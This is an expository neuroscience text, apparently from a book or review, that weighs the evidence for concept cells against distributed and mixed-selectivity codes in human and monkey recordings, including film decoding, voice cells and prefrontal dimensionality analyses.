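Quian Quiroga and colleagues gave three reasons in 2005 for not claiming that one cell stands for one person. Some units responded to more than one person or object, and a half-hour session can test only a tiny part of what a patient knows. They also thought that they were unlikely to have found an effective picture so often if each cell responded to only one person or thing. If each cell stood for one of 10,000 to 30,000 things, 94 pictures should include the right one for roughly three to nine of the 993 units, but 51 units passed the test for a particular person or thing. This estimate assumes that cells are spread evenly over everything a person knows. More hits would be expected if celebrities and personal favorites have more cells than other things, so the argument is suggestive rather than decisive.

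Lettvin's original joke already had 18,000 cells for one mother, so the large number of cells per concept is not an objection in itself. More importantly, the same cells often respond to other people too, and these people tend to be connected with the first. *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory* (Arruda and Quian Quiroga, 2026) shows a cell that fired for the actor Mr. T, in photographs and as a written name, and also for Dolph Lundgren. Both played opponents of Rocky in the *Rocky* films, but the cell did not fire for Sylvester Stallone, who played Rocky. Labelling the cell "Mr. T" would therefore leave out Lundgren, while "characters from *Rocky*" would wrongly include Stallone's character.

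Such associations can form quickly. Arruda and Quian Quiroga describe an experiment in which patients learned to pair two unrelated items. Some cells that had responded to only one item began to respond to the other as well. In about half of these cases, the new response came as quickly as the old one, which suggests that the cell's tuning had changed, rather than that the second item reminded the patient of the first. If so, a correct label for a cell may become incomplete within hours.

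Some writers still defend the stronger interpretation. *An extension of the localist representation theory* argues that grandmother cells are widespread in the brain. Its evidence includes a hippocampal cell that fired for three pictures of Oprah Winfrey and for her written and spoken name. The cell also fired, less strongly, for Whoopi Goldberg. *A theory of the brain*, another defense of selective coding, mentions one cell that responded to the Tower of Pisa and the Eiffel Tower but to no other landmark, and another that responded to a spider and a snake but to no other animal. Each of these pairs might fit a broader label, such as "famous towers", but defenders can make almost any cell look selective if they choose the label after seeing its responses.

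A recent study of "feature neurons" in the hippocampus and amygdala raises a different challenge. The firing of these neurons seems to follow the visual similarity of faces. If this is right, a cell may respond to two people because they look alike. Arruda and Quian Quiroga reply that the study showed each picture only once and accepted responses just two standard deviations above the resting level, so many of the responses could be false positives. They add that the responses came too late to reflect visual processing. The evidence from names seems stronger, because a written name does not look like a face. However, only eight of the 132 responsive units in the 2005 study fired for both a person or object and its name. Visual similarity cannot explain those eight, but it could still contribute to the responses of some of the others.

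### Information in the less selective cells

The search for concept cells favors units that respond strongly to very few pictures. Reber and colleagues warn that this may exaggerate how often cells respond in an all-or-none way, so they also analyzed every unit they had recorded, including the 84% that met no response criterion. Pictures from the same category produced more similar activity across the population than pictures from different categories, even among the units that met no criterion. Decoders trained on half of the pictures in each category classified the other half well above chance. When decoders trained to identify individual pictures made mistakes, they tended to choose another picture from the same category.

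The medial temporal lobe has a distributed code for categories alongside its very selective cells. A 2025 study, *Distributed Temporal Coding of Visual Memory Categories in Human Hippocampal Neurons*, found that information about five picture categories was spread over many hippocampal cells, each contributing only at certain moments. How researchers show the pictures may also affect the results. Valdez, Papesh and colleagues, in *Distributed representation of visual objects by single neurons in the human brain*, point out that the evidence for cells that encode one object came from experiments that presented each object several times.

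Memories of recent events may also use a sparse code. Wixted and colleagues (2014) asked nine patients to study a list of words and then distinguish them from new words. In the hippocampus, each studied word produced a strong response in only a small percentage of cells, and each cell responded strongly to only a small percentage of the studied words. The code was sparse by both measures, but different cells still responded to some of the same words, and the researchers called it sparse and distributed.

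### Four pictures and five questions

A cell that responds to the same person in different photographs might still respond differently depending on the task. Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context*, tested this with 16 patients and 3,109 units. Each trial began with one of five questions, such as "Bigger?" or "Like better?". The patient then saw two pictures in succession and chose the one that best answered the question. Each session used four pictures, and over 300 trials each picture appeared 30 times with each question.

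The researchers used a two-way analysis of variance, which splits a unit's average response to picture *i* after question *j* into four parts:

*r*ᵢⱼ = *m* + *p*ᵢ + *q*ⱼ + *c*ᵢⱼ.

*m* is the unit's overall average, *p*ᵢ is the effect of the picture averaged over questions, and *q*ⱼ is the effect of the question averaged over pictures. The interaction *c*ᵢⱼ is the remainder, which is zero if the two effects add. A nonzero interaction therefore indicates nonlinear mixed selectivity. The analysis tests whether each effect is larger than the variation between trials would produce by chance. Bausch and colleagues used a significance threshold of *p* < 0.001, which should give about three false positives per effect among 3,109 units.

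| Significant effects | Units |
|---|---|
| Picture only | 511 |
| Question only | 119 |
| Picture and question | 55 |
| Picture and interaction | 13 |
| Question and interaction | 8 |
| Picture, question and interaction | 18 |
| Interaction only | 11 |
| None | 2,374 |

The picture affected 597 units, the question affected 200, and 50 showed an interaction between picture and question. One unit fired for a picture of a biscuit whatever the question was. Another fired for every picture after the question "Older?", and a third fired for a picture of a train only after the question "Brighter?".

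A cell of the third kind should usually show other effects besides an interaction. If a cell fires for just one of the 20 combinations of picture and question, its average response is also higher for that picture and for that question. The interaction accounts for about 63% of the variation between its 20 average responses, the question for 21% and the picture for 16%. This may be why 39 of the 50 units with an interaction had at least one other significant effect.

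### Are the two populations separate?

Bausch and colleagues describe the picture and question populations as "largely separate", and 524 of the 597 picture units had no significant question effect. The other 73 had both effects. If the two effects were independent, about 38 units (597 × 200 / 3,109) would have both, and the number would rarely differ from that by more than about ten by chance. The actual overlap is nearly twice as large, and excluding the 18 units that also had an interaction still leaves 55.

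The excess also appears within the hippocampus and the amygdala, so pooling different brain areas does not explain it. In the hippocampus, the question affected 21% of picture units and 7% of the others. In the amygdala, it affected 8% and 2%. The differences in the other two areas were not significant. The populations are separate in the sense that most units passed only one of the two tests, but a unit that passed one was more likely than average to pass the other.

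Some of this excess may not come from cells that combine the two kinds of information. A unit with many spikes and little noise is more likely to pass any test, and a multi-unit could contain one picture cell and one question cell. The strict threshold, however, can lead to an undercount of units that carry both kinds of information, because a unit with a weak question effect may fail the test and be counted as "picture only". The count of 511 is therefore an upper limit on how many of the 597 picture units carry only picture information.

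To test whether the information also generalizes, the researchers trained linear decoders on groups of 151 question units, drawn at random from all sessions. The decoders identified the question with 87% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing. Decoders trained on responses to one picture identified the question during the other pictures with 76% accuracy. A linear decoder could not transfer this well if the question signal took a completely different form for each picture. The drop from 87% to 76% may reflect some mixing of question and picture signals, or the smaller amount of training data. Decoders using picture units identified the picture with 99.5% accuracy, even when trained and tested on different questions.

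The high accuracies partly reflect the choice of units, because the researchers selected units that showed an effect in the same experiment. They also combined units from different patients, and noise in units from different patients could not be correlated. With the units from a single session, decoders identified the question only 26% of the time.

### Objections from the referees

In the published *Peer Review File*, one referee objected that the experiment was biased in favor of picture units. Before each session, the researchers had shown about 100 pictures and chosen four to activate as many selective units as possible, but they had not screened the questions. The authors agreed that this increased the number of picture units, so the numbers 597 and 200 do not show which kind of cell is more common in the brain.

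The same referee also noted that the screening was itself a context, without any of the five questions, so it may have favored cells whose responses do not depend on context. In reply, the researchers trained decoders on the main experiment and tested them on the screening data from a few hours earlier. On wires with picture units, accuracy was 49%, about the same as the 44% within the main experiment and well above the 25% expected by chance. This is good evidence that the responses did not depend on the questions being asked. It does not entirely remove the selection problem, because a cell that responded to a picture only when the patient was comparing prices would have been silent during screening, and the researchers would have had no reason to choose its picture.

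Another referee asked why the threshold was 0.001 and suggested calculating significance by shuffling the trial labels. The authors did so and found largely the same groups of units. This result supports the *p*-value calculation but does not show how the overlap would change under a more lenient threshold.

The longest dispute was about the word "context". Two referees noted that a question such as "Bigger?" directs attention to size, so a question unit might signal what the patient is attending to. The authors replied that these units distinguished the questions before any picture appeared and kept doing so until the patient made a choice. They eventually narrowed their claim to "task context", as opposed to background context such as the room where something happens, which satisfied the two referees. The third still thought the experiment did not support the broad claims in the paper's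 discussion, because it was limited to task context and to pictures that strongly activated the recorded units.

### What one of these cells reveals

An observer who sees only the biscuit unit fire can infer that the biscuit is on the screen, but not which of the five questions was asked. An ideal question unit would identify the question but leave four possible pictures. Together, the two units would identify one of the 20 combinations. In this respect the code resembles the attribute code in the worked example. The brain may link the two populations through timing. Bausch and colleagues found that picture units in the entorhinal cortex, which provides input to the hippocampus, tended to fire about 40 milliseconds before hippocampal question units. This pattern appeared during and after the experiment but not before it. The finding is tentative because the data came from only six sessions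 with four patients, and the effect was significant in three of the sessions.

Even the biscuit unit's firing reliably indicates the biscuit only within the experiment, where there were just three other pictures. In daily life, the same unit might fire for dozens of other things. The experiment also varied the order of the pictures. According to the authors' replies, about 15% of picture units and 18% of question units also responded differently depending on whether a picture came first or second.

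Concept cells also usually leave out visual detail. Rey, Gori and colleagues (2020), in *Single Neuron Coding of Identity in the Human Hippocampal Formation*, argue that cells in the medial temporal lobe tend not to represent sensory features, and that a full memory combines their activity with details held in the neocortex. If the Jennifer Aniston cell fires, an observer may have good reason to think the patient is looking at her, but would need other cells to tell which photograph the patient is seeing.

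## A feature film decoded from the medial temporal lobe

Researchers usually find concept cells by showing one familiar person or thing at a time on a plain screen. In a film, people move, turn away and share the picture with others. In *Decoding movie content from neuronal population activity*, Gerken, Darcher and colleagues (2025) recorded from the same brain region, the medial temporal lobe, during a whole feature film. Most single units carried almost no information about who was on the screen, but the same units together carried a moderate amount. A distributed code would produce this result, but so would some other codes.

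### The recordings and the measure of success

Twenty-nine epilepsy patients watched the 83-minute film *500 Days of Summer*, dubbed into German. The researchers chose it because its lead actors were not well known in Germany. They recorded 2,286 units in the amygdala, the hippocampus and nearby cortex, with 30 to 137 per patient. They labeled every frame for whether any person was visible, which of the characters Summer, Tom and McKenzie were visible, and whether the setting was indoors or outdoors. They also marked camera cuts, where the viewing angle changes, and scene cuts, where the film moves to another place or time. Because all the patients saw the same frames, the researchers could line up the recordings and treat the units as one large population.

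Some of these labels are very unbalanced. A person is visible in about 95% of frames, so a decoder that always gives the answer "person" is right 95% of the time without using any brain activity. Gerken and colleagues therefore measured success with Cohen's kappa,

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the share of frames on which the decoder agrees with the label and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 0 for the decoder that always answers "person" and 1 for a perfect one. Summer is visible in about half of the frames, so *p*ₑ is 0.5 for her, and a kappa of 0.31 means that the decoder is right on about 66% of frames.

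### One unit against 2,286

To test single-unit decoding, the researchers counted each unit's spikes from 800 milliseconds before a frame to 800 milliseconds after it. They chose the spike-count threshold that best separated frames with Summer from frames without her in one part of the film, then applied it to another part. Most units scored close to 0. LSTM networks each trained on a single unit that responded to Summer mostly did no better.

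An LSTM given the activity of all the units scored 0.31 for Summer, 0.23 for Tom, 0.36 for the presence of any person and 0.31 for indoors versus outdoors. It scored 0.20 for scene cuts and 0.18 for camera cuts. All six scores were well above chance. A linear readout of each unit's total spike count did as well as the LSTM for characters and settings, so the information about them did not depend on the order of the spikes or on complicated combinations of units. The linear readout was worse only for cuts, where timing matters more.

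The population decoder still got about a third of the frames wrong for Summer. Part of its advantage came from pooling 29 patients who watched the same film, which tends to average out noise that differs between people. When the researchers trained linear readouts on one patient at a time, kappa for Summer was near 0 in some patients and above 0.2 in only four, compared with 0.28 for the pooled units.

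### Removing the responsive units

Gerken and colleagues next asked whether a few responsive units carried the result. They called a unit responsive to Summer if it fired more in the second after she appeared than in the second before. Only 46 units met this criterion. Far more units responded to camera cuts. In the parahippocampal cortex, a scene-sensitive region next to the hippocampus, 193 of 373 units did.

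The researchers then retrained the decoder without the responsive units. It decoded Summer almost as well as before, so most of the information about Summer was available from the other units. Its performance on camera cuts fell clearly, and a decoder that used only the responsive units did almost as well on cuts as one that used the full population. Information about cuts was therefore concentrated in the responsive units.

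The 46 Summer units still did better than an equal number of non-responsive units from the whole population, though within single brain regions the two groups were about equal. The result for cuts does not show that one cut unit can be read alone, because the researchers reported the single-unit threshold test only for Summer.

They also ranked the units by their weights in a linear readout for Summer. The best 500 reached a kappa of 0.38, better than the whole population, presumably because the other units added more noise than information. Seventy-eight units were in the top 500 in all five rankings, which used different parts of the film, compared with about one expected by chance. However, the rankings shared much of their training data, so they would agree somewhat even if the weights partly reflected coincidences in those scenes.

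Few of these 78 units were among the responsive ones. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because even if all 46 responsive units had been in the top 500, they would have made up only 9% of that group. A large weight also does not prove that a unit carries information about Summer, since a unit can help a decoder by cancelling noise it shares with other units, as in the worked example with correlated noise.

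### Two leaks that inflate the results

Population decoders have thousands of adjustable weights, so they are easy to test unfairly. Gerken and colleagues found two testing mistakes that would have greatly changed their results.

Dividing the film at random into training and test samples can inflate the decoder's accuracy. The researchers took a sample every 80 milliseconds, but each sample covered 1.6 seconds of activity, so neighboring samples shared 19 of their 20 time bins. A random split therefore places near-copies of most test samples in the training set, and the decoder can match a test sample to its near-copy and repeat the label without learning any general rule for Summer. Kappa for Summer was 0.99 with random splits, but fell to 0.31 when the researchers used continuous stretches of film and left out 32 seconds between training and test data. The gap has to be much longer than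 1.6 seconds because both the film and the brain's background activity change slowly. Gerken and colleagues suspect that random splits also inflated the high accuracies in a similar 2023 study by Zhang and colleagues.

This leak also distorts the comparison between single units and populations. The joint activity of 2,286 units can identify a particular moment of the film almost uniquely, which a single unit's spike count cannot do. A random split therefore helps the population decoder far more than the single-unit decoder, and would make a code look more distributed than it is.

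The other leak comes from using test data to choose units. The researchers at first combined rankings from several models, some of which had trained on scenes that were later used to test others. With the top 150 units from this combined ranking, kappa rose to 0.52, even though the final decoder never trained on its own test scenes.

Selection alone can do this. Suppose 2,286 units carry no information, and each has an even chance of correctly indicating whether Summer is in a scene. Over 20 scenes, about three units on average will be right 17 or more times. Those three will look like excellent detectors if they are tested on the same 20 scenes, but on average they will do no better than chance on the next 20. To prevent this, the researchers made each ranking without any data from the scenes used to test it, and this procedure gave the peak of 0.38.

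### Is the code for Summer distributed?

Gerken and colleagues conclude that the brain uses a population code for characters. The public reviews of *Decoding movie content from neuronal population activity* raise several doubts about this inference, and the published numbers suggest a few more.

Noise could explain much of the result. If 500 equally good units with independent noise are right 69% of the time together (a kappa of 0.38), each would be right only about 50.9% of the time alone. This holds whether the units also respond to other characters or only to Summer, so a population of very noisy cells that respond only to Summer would produce the same result. Repeated viewings would help to separate the two cases by averaging out the noise.

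The test for responsive units may also have missed selective ones. Gerken and colleagues confirmed to the referees that they had looked only for increases in firing. A unit that fell silent when Summer appeared would therefore count as non-responsive, and so might one whose firing changed only after she had been on screen for a while. Units also had to fire in at least a third of her appearances to be tested, so a cell that fired rarely, but only for Summer, would remain in the non-responsive population.

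Kappa is not a good way to find such cells either, because it penalizes a unit for every frame with Summer in which it stays silent. A unit that fires only when she is visible, but in just 5% of those frames, has a precision of 1 but a kappa of only 0.05, which looks like chance. Seven such units firing independently would together reach a kappa of 0.30, about as good as the whole recorded population. Nothing suggests that the recordings contained seven perfect Summer cells, but a low kappa for each unit does not rule them out. Calculating each unit's precision would be a more direct test.

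Conversely, some of the 46 responsive units may not have been selective. The test checked only whether a unit responded when Summer appeared, so a unit that fires for any new face could pass. Some may also have passed by chance. The paper's significance threshold is 0.001 in the results but 0.01 in the methods, and at 0.01 about 23 of the 2,286 units would pass by chance. If many of the 46 were unselective or passed by chance, removing all 46 should do little harm.

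A film's contents are also correlated. Summer may appear more often with Tom, in certain rooms or in certain kinds of shot, and a decoder could use any of these to guess that she is present. One referee was most concerned about motion, which affects much of the visual system. Gerken and colleagues replied that cuts involve large visual changes, and that mainly the parahippocampal cortex tracked them. The amygdala was the best region for decoding Summer, which is some evidence against motion as the whole explanation. A network trained only on Summer can still learn to use activity caused by Tom, so training a separate network for each label does not reduce the problem of correlated labels, although Gerken and colleagues argued that it does.

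Her voice is another possible cue, since the labels covered only what was visible. A decoder for whether Summer was part of the scene, even when off camera, reached 0.27, close to the 0.31 for whether she was visible. The amygdala may represent her presence abstractly, or the decoder could be relying on features of her scenes. A better test would train the decoder on some settings and companions and test it on others. Darcher, Gerken and colleagues (2026) have released the recordings, with labels for the main characters' speech, in *Human neuron activity during an 83-minute movie*, so other researchers can now try this.

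Evidence from memory makes a purely visual explanation less likely for populations in general. *Reading specific memories from human neurons before and after sleep* (2025) describes decoders trained on spikes recorded while patients watched an audiovisual episode once. The decoders predicted when the patients later recalled particular people or places. Motion and lighting on a screen cannot directly explain activity during recall. The experiment does not show how many concepts each unit served.

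The film study shows that a population can carry information about a character without obvious single-unit responses. A distributed code requires each informative unit to represent many characters, and the study does not show this.

### Selective and broad cells for voices

Giamundo, Trapeau and colleagues (2025) measured the tuning of single cells more carefully in *Voice identity invariance by anterior temporal lobe neurons*. They played two macaques 25 "coo" calls, five from each of five unfamiliar monkeys, and repeated each call at least 27 times per session. They recorded from an area near the front of the temporal lobe that responds more to macaque calls than to other sounds, and analyzed the 217 cells that responded to at least one coo.

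They scored each cell's preference for one caller as

PI = (*n* − Σ*r*ᵢ/*r*ₘₐₓ) / (*n* − 1),

where *n* is the number of callers, *r*ᵢ is the cell's average response to caller *i* minus its response to the least effective caller, and *r*ₘₐₓ is the largest of these values. A cell that responds above its minimum to only one caller scores 1. The average cell scored 0.7, which the researchers describe as strong selectivity. But the formula always sets the lowest response to 0 and divides by the highest, however small the difference between them. A cell whose five averages differed only through noise would score about 0.63 on average, so 0.7 is less impressive than it sounds.

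A separate test measured whether each cell distinguished all five calls of its preferred caller from the other 20. Of the 44 cells with preference scores above 0.8, 34 passed, compared with 11 of the 44 with the lowest scores. The high-scoring cells therefore marked one caller more reliably, even if the score exaggerates selectivity.

A decoder using the whole population identified the caller with 88% accuracy 100 milliseconds after the call began, compared with 20% for guessing. Each group of 44 also did better than chance. The selective group was more accurate, but the broadly tuned group peaked earlier, at 80 milliseconds rather than 120. Giamundo and colleagues conclude that voice identity relies on a distributed code rather than on a few highly selective cells.

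The success of the broadly tuned cells is not surprising, since a unit that responds to several conditions can carry more information about which one is present than a dedicated unit does, as in the worked example. But the selective cells did better anyway, perhaps because their responses were more consistent across calls. The comparison shows that an observer could manage without the selective cells, but not whether the monkey's brain could, because the researchers did not silence either group.

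The decoder's task was also easier than recognizing a voice. The researchers trained it on some repetitions of the 25 calls and tested it on other repetitions of the same calls, so it could succeed partly by learning individual sounds. The random splits in the film study had a similar problem, although here different repetitions at least had independent noise. The distances between population patterns are better evidence for voice recognition. Different calls from one monkey produced more similar patterns than calls from different monkeys, even after the researchers accounted for the calls' average sound spectra. A natural next step would be to test the decoder on calls left out of its training.

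### Why still pictures give a different impression

Selective cells were harder to find with the film than with still pictures because the actors were unfamiliar, several characters could be visible at once, and nobody tracked where the patients were looking. According to one referee, a 2007 study by Quian Quiroga and colleagues found that responsive cells accounted for the decoding of individual pictures and other cells added nothing. Gerken and colleagues agreed that the novelty of the film's characters might explain the difference.

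Picture studies suggest that 0.2% to 0.5% of cells respond to a given concept. At that rate, a sample of 2,286 cells should contain about five to eleven that respond to a familiar person, so most of the 29 patients would contribute none. There would probably be fewer for an unfamiliar character. The absence of strong Summer cells from most recordings is therefore little evidence that the patients lacked such cells for their own relatives.

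Cells can also remain selective during a story. In *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses* (2025), patients heard about or saw the same person or place in two different stories. Of the cells that initially responded to that person or place, 97% did not change their response with the story during learning, and none changed it during recall. Fewer than 1% of the initially non-responsive cells responded to a particular person or place in only one story. Decoders using all the cells could identify the person or place but not the story. The cells also responded consistently when patients just looked at pictures, so narrative alone does not seem to turn a selective code into a distributed one.

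### Words that share hippocampal cells

Studies of speech reach nearly the opposite conclusion. In *A vectorial code for semantics in human hippocampus*, Franch, Mickiewicz and colleagues (2025) recorded hundreds of hippocampal neurons while people listened to stories. Single cells responded to words from several unrelated categories, but the population carried information about each word's meaning in context. Words with more distant meanings tended to produce more distant population patterns. This held only when the researchers measured meaning with language models that take the surrounding words into account, and the relationship reversed with models that give each word one fixed meaning.

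*Polysemanticity in Human Hippocampal Neurons* (Yan and Hayden, 2026) describes a more detailed study by the same research group. Fifteen patients heard 47 minutes of podcasts containing 7,346 words while the researchers recorded 498 hippocampal neurons. For each neuron, the researchers fitted a model that predicted its response to a noun from 100 numbers summarizing how the language model GPT-2 represents that noun. They then used the fitted model to predict the neuron's responses to 50,000 nouns. The predicted responses typically peaked in several different areas of meaning, and a neuron's preferred nouns tended to be even less related to each other than nouns picked at random.

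The researchers also divided the population's activity into 13 components and looked at the words that activated each one most. These words were significantly more related in meaning than random words for only one component, about as related for eight, and significantly less related for four. This makes it harder to argue that a cell is selective by finding a broad label, such as "things to do with Christmas", that covers all its preferred words.

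The tuning was also fairly dense. On a scale where 1 means firing for a single word and 0 means firing equally for all words, the neurons averaged 0.37, though they varied widely. If this scale is one minus the sparseness measure *a* used by Rolls and Treves, the average corresponds to an *a* of about 0.63, close to the 0.65 they reported for cells in the macaque inferior temporal cortex.

The main weakness is that the evidence for broad tuning comes largely from a model. Most nouns occur only a few times in 47 minutes, so nobody measured a neuron's response to 50,000 of them. A model based on 100 general dimensions of meaning cannot easily describe a neuron that fires for only one name, and it may make narrow tuning look broad. Yan and Hayden report the same results with a model that favors a small number of dimensions. This eases the concern about one source of bias, but that model still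 predicts responses from general properties of words.

They also compared the recordings with simulated concept cells, which had much sparser responses and whose patterns did not reflect similarities in meaning. The comparison is useful for sparseness but less so for meaning, because real concept cells often respond to associated people or things, and the simulation could not have reproduced this if it assigned concepts to cells at random.

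The studies also found different effects of context. Yan and Hayden found that neurons' tuning changed between stories in all 15 patients. A model in which the preceding words could alter a neuron's tuning predicted its activity better than one that only added their effect. About a quarter of the neurons carried detectable information only in the model with this interaction, a clear case of nonlinear mixed selectivity. Bausch and colleagues found an interaction between picture and question in fewer than 2% of their units.

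Part of the disagreement may come from what counts as context. Asking "Bigger?" about a picture of a biscuit does not change what the picture shows, but the words before "bank" can change what "bank" means. A neuron that responds to riverbanks and not to financial institutions would look context-dependent if the researcher treated "bank" as one condition, but perfectly selective if the two meanings were separate conditions. Treating distinct meanings as one condition should inflate the effect of context in studies of speech, but it cannot explain the whole disagreement, since most nouns do not have such distinct meanings.

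Yan and Hayden do not think their results rule out concept cells. They suggest that selective and distributed coding form a continuum, and that isolated pictures favor selective coding while the rapid flow of speech favors distributed coding. Nastase, Zada and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying the structures of language in a neural population code*, go further and argue that the brain handles all levels of language with distributed patterns, in which one unit can be tuned to a mixture of sounds, grammar and meaning.

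Alternatively, the experiments may mostly describe different cells. Picture studies select the minority of cells that respond strongly to a few people or things, while the speech studies include many cells that wouldn't meet that criterion. To find out, researchers could identify concept cells with pictures and then record the same cells during hours of ordinary speech. If a cell that fires for one actress also fires reliably for unrelated words, its apparent selectivity came from the limited set of pictures. If it fires only when someone mentions her, selective and distributed codes coexist in the same region.

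## Prefrontal cells tuned to mixtures of task variables

Researchers cannot control how people, places and words occur together in films and podcasts, but in a laboratory task they can present every combination of a few variables and test whether a cell responds to one variable or to a mixture. Many such experiments record from monkeys' prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that helps an animal hold information in mind and follow rules. Cells that respond to mixtures, which are said to have mixed selectivity, are common there and long puzzled physiologists who were looking for cells specialized for single variables. Mattia Rigotti and colleagues showed in *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks* (2013) that such cells can jointly carry information about a variable even when no single cell distinguishes its values on average.

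### A memory task with 24 conditions

Rigotti and colleagues reanalyzed recordings of 237 prefrontal cells from two monkeys. On each trial, a monkey saw two different objects one after the other, with a delay after each, and had to remember the objects and their order. The memory test alternated between two tasks in blocks of 100 to 150 trials. In the recognition task, the monkey saw another sequence and released a bar if it matched the original. In the recall task, it saw three objects at once and had to look at the two from the sequence in their original order. The first object was one of four and the second was one of the remaining three, so with two tasks there were 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 conditions.

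Most cells responded to at least one of the three variables (the task, the first object and the second object), and many responded to nonlinear mixtures of them. One cell fired when object C came first, and more strongly in the recognition task. Another fired mainly for objects A and D when they came second, but only in the recall task and only if C had come first. If that cell fired strongly, an observer could infer the task and the first object but not whether the second object was A or D.

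The amount of nonlinear mixing varies across recordings. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal* reports limited amounts in both regions, with more in the prefrontal one, and some other studies found none. The task, the amount of training and the threshold for significance probably all affect how much is found.

### Removing each cell's average preference

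Physiologists usually call a cell selective for the task if its average activity differs between recognition and recall. Each average covers 12 combinations of objects, so it can hide differences between individual conditions. Rigotti and colleagues tested how much information these differences carry by adding noise to each cell's activity. They chose the noise to make the cell's averages for the two tasks equal while keeping the differences between individual conditions.

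A made-up example with one cell and only two objects shows the effect. The cell's firing rates are in spikes per second, and the added noise averages 2 on recall trials.

| | Object A | Object B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | 12 | 6 | 9 |
| Recall | 4 | 10 | 7 |
| Recall with added noise | 6 | 12 | 9 |

After the change, the cell's average rate is the same in both tasks. A rate of 12 could mean object A in the recognition task or object B in the recall task. But an observer who learns from other cells that the object was A can infer from this rate that the task was recognition.

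Using the original activity, population decoders identified the task and each of the two objects with accuracy that peaked near 100%. After the researchers equalized each cell's average activity across the values of a variable, decoders still identified that variable more often than chance. Accuracy for the task was at chance early in the trial and rose toward the original level as the monkey memorized more objects. Subtracting the linear part of each cell's mixed selectivity instead gave similar results.

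Part of this rise follows from arithmetic. Before the first object appears, the two tasks are the only conditions, so equalizing their averages removes all the information in the average rates. There are eight conditions after the first object and 24 after the second. With equal averages in every cell, any weighted sum of the cells also has the same average in both tasks, so it cannot be above a threshold in every recognition condition and below it in every recall condition. A single linear readout can therefore classify at most seven of the eight conditions correctly, or 23 of the 24. A decoder that first identifies the whole condition and then looks up the task does not have this limit.

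Accuracy also rose with the number of cells. To estimate accuracy for 1,000 cells, Rigotti and colleagues made artificial cells by relabeling the objects, for example by treating a real cell's responses to A, B, C and D as responses to B, D, A and C. The result for 1,000 cells is therefore an extrapolation. It assumes, plausibly, that a larger sample would contain cells with the same kinds of tuning for other objects. They also combined cells from different sessions, which removes any shared noise, but they found that this hardly affected accuracy.

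Rigotti and colleagues kept every cell in their control and removed only each cell's average preference, although the neuroscientist Nancy Padilla-Coreano, in The Transmitter's *This paper changed my life*, describes the control as removing the cells that responded selectively. Gerken and colleagues did something like that with their film recordings. Equalizing the averages is stricter in one respect, because it also removes preferences too weak to pass a test for responsiveness. The remaining information about the task must come from how each cell's response to the task depends on the objects.

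### Counting the groupings a linear readout can make

Rigotti and colleagues argue that nonlinear mixing is beneficial because it gives the neural code high dimensionality. Dimensionality is the smallest number of axes needed to describe the average activity patterns for all the conditions. It is hard to measure directly because noise scatters the patterns in every direction, so a code with few dimensions can seem to have many.

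The researchers therefore counted the two-way groupings of the conditions that a linear readout could make. They trained the readout to give the same output on every trial of a condition and tested it on trials it had not seen. If *N* is the estimated number of groupings that it can make, the dimensionality is

*d* = log₂ *N*.

With 24 conditions there are 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million) groupings, so *d* can be at most 24. During the delay after the second object, the estimate approached this maximum as the number of cells grew. Relabeled cells were added where the analysis needed more than the 237 real ones. Simulated cells with pure selectivity and similar noise gave fewer than eight dimensions, as expected from geometry: one axis is enough to separate the two tasks and three are enough for each of the two sets of four objects, for a total of seven.

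The formula is reliable only for large numbers of inputs. The attribute code in the worked example had three dimensions, but the formula would give 6.7 because the code allowed 104 of the 256 groupings. The comparison between real and simulated cells therefore matters more than the exact values.

A code with one cell per condition would also allow every grouping, as the condition code did in the worked example. It could still do so after the control for average preferences, because a cell that fires in only one of the 24 conditions still marks that condition once the averages are equal. Rigotti and colleagues ruled out such a code by showing that the activity was fairly dense and that the most selective responses contributed little to the dimensionality. This analysis therefore supports a distributed code more directly than the control does.

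### What changes when the monkey makes a mistake

If high dimensionality helps the monkey choose correctly, it should be lower when the monkey makes a mistake. The researchers could test this only in the recall task, which had enough errors, and only with 121 of the cells. On correct trials, dimensionality was near its maximum of 12. It was significantly lower on error trials, and differences in the number of trials, average firing rate or variability of single cells did not explain the drop.

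The monkeys apparently still remembered the objects, since decoders trained on correct trials identified both objects just as accurately on error trials. When the researchers removed the linear part of each cell's response, the dimensionality still fell on error trials. Removing the nonlinear part almost eliminated the difference between correct and error trials, so the change was in how the cells combined the variables.

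This fits the idea that nonlinear mixtures help the brain turn a memory into the right response. A readout cell that receives these mixtures can learn any two-way choice among the conditions by changing only its own weights, so an animal could learn a new task without changing the rest of the circuit.

However, the evidence is correlational, and a lapse of attention could disturb the mixtures and independently cause the mistake. The estimated dimensionality also depends on how consistent the responses are, because the readout must give the same answer on every trial of a condition. If a cell's mixtures vary from one error trial to the next, the estimate falls even if the activity on each trial is as complex as before. Rigotti and colleagues suspect that something like this happens. They think influences unrelated to the task affect nonlinear mixtures more than pure responses, which makes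 nonlinear mixing "most useful but also most fragile".

### Generalizing to conditions the decoder has not seen

A code that allows every grouping can generalize poorly. In the worked example, suppose a decoder learns to tell squares from circles using three of the four squares and three of the four circles. With the attribute code, it relies on the unit for squares and classifies the remaining two pictures correctly. With the condition code, it does no better than chance on those two pictures, because their units were never active during training. The code with all seven products has the same problem, because its patterns are also all equally far apart.

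Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, used this kind of test on recordings from monkeys. Their measure, cross-condition generalization performance, is a decoder's accuracy on conditions absent from its training data, averaged over all the ways of choosing which conditions to leave out. An ordinary test uses new trials of the conditions the decoder was trained on. High cross-condition accuracy requires the decoded variable to change the population's activity in roughly the same direction whatever the other variables are.

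Two monkeys learned to respond to four images by releasing a button or continuing to hold it. Correct responses to two of the images earned a reward. Every 50 to 70 trials, the correct action for all four images switched without warning, so the monkeys had to keep track of which of two sets of rules, or contexts, applied. They seemed to understand this structure, because after a switch they usually got the first image wrong but then did better than chance on images they had not yet seen in the new context.

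The researchers recorded 1,378 cells in the hippocampus and two prefrontal areas, the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and the anterior cingulate cortex. The task had eight conditions, which can be split into two groups of four in 35 ways. Three of these splits correspond to context, reward and action. Before each image appeared, the context and the previous trial's reward generalized across conditions in all three areas. The previous action generalized only in the prefrontal areas, although it could also be decoded from the hippocampus.

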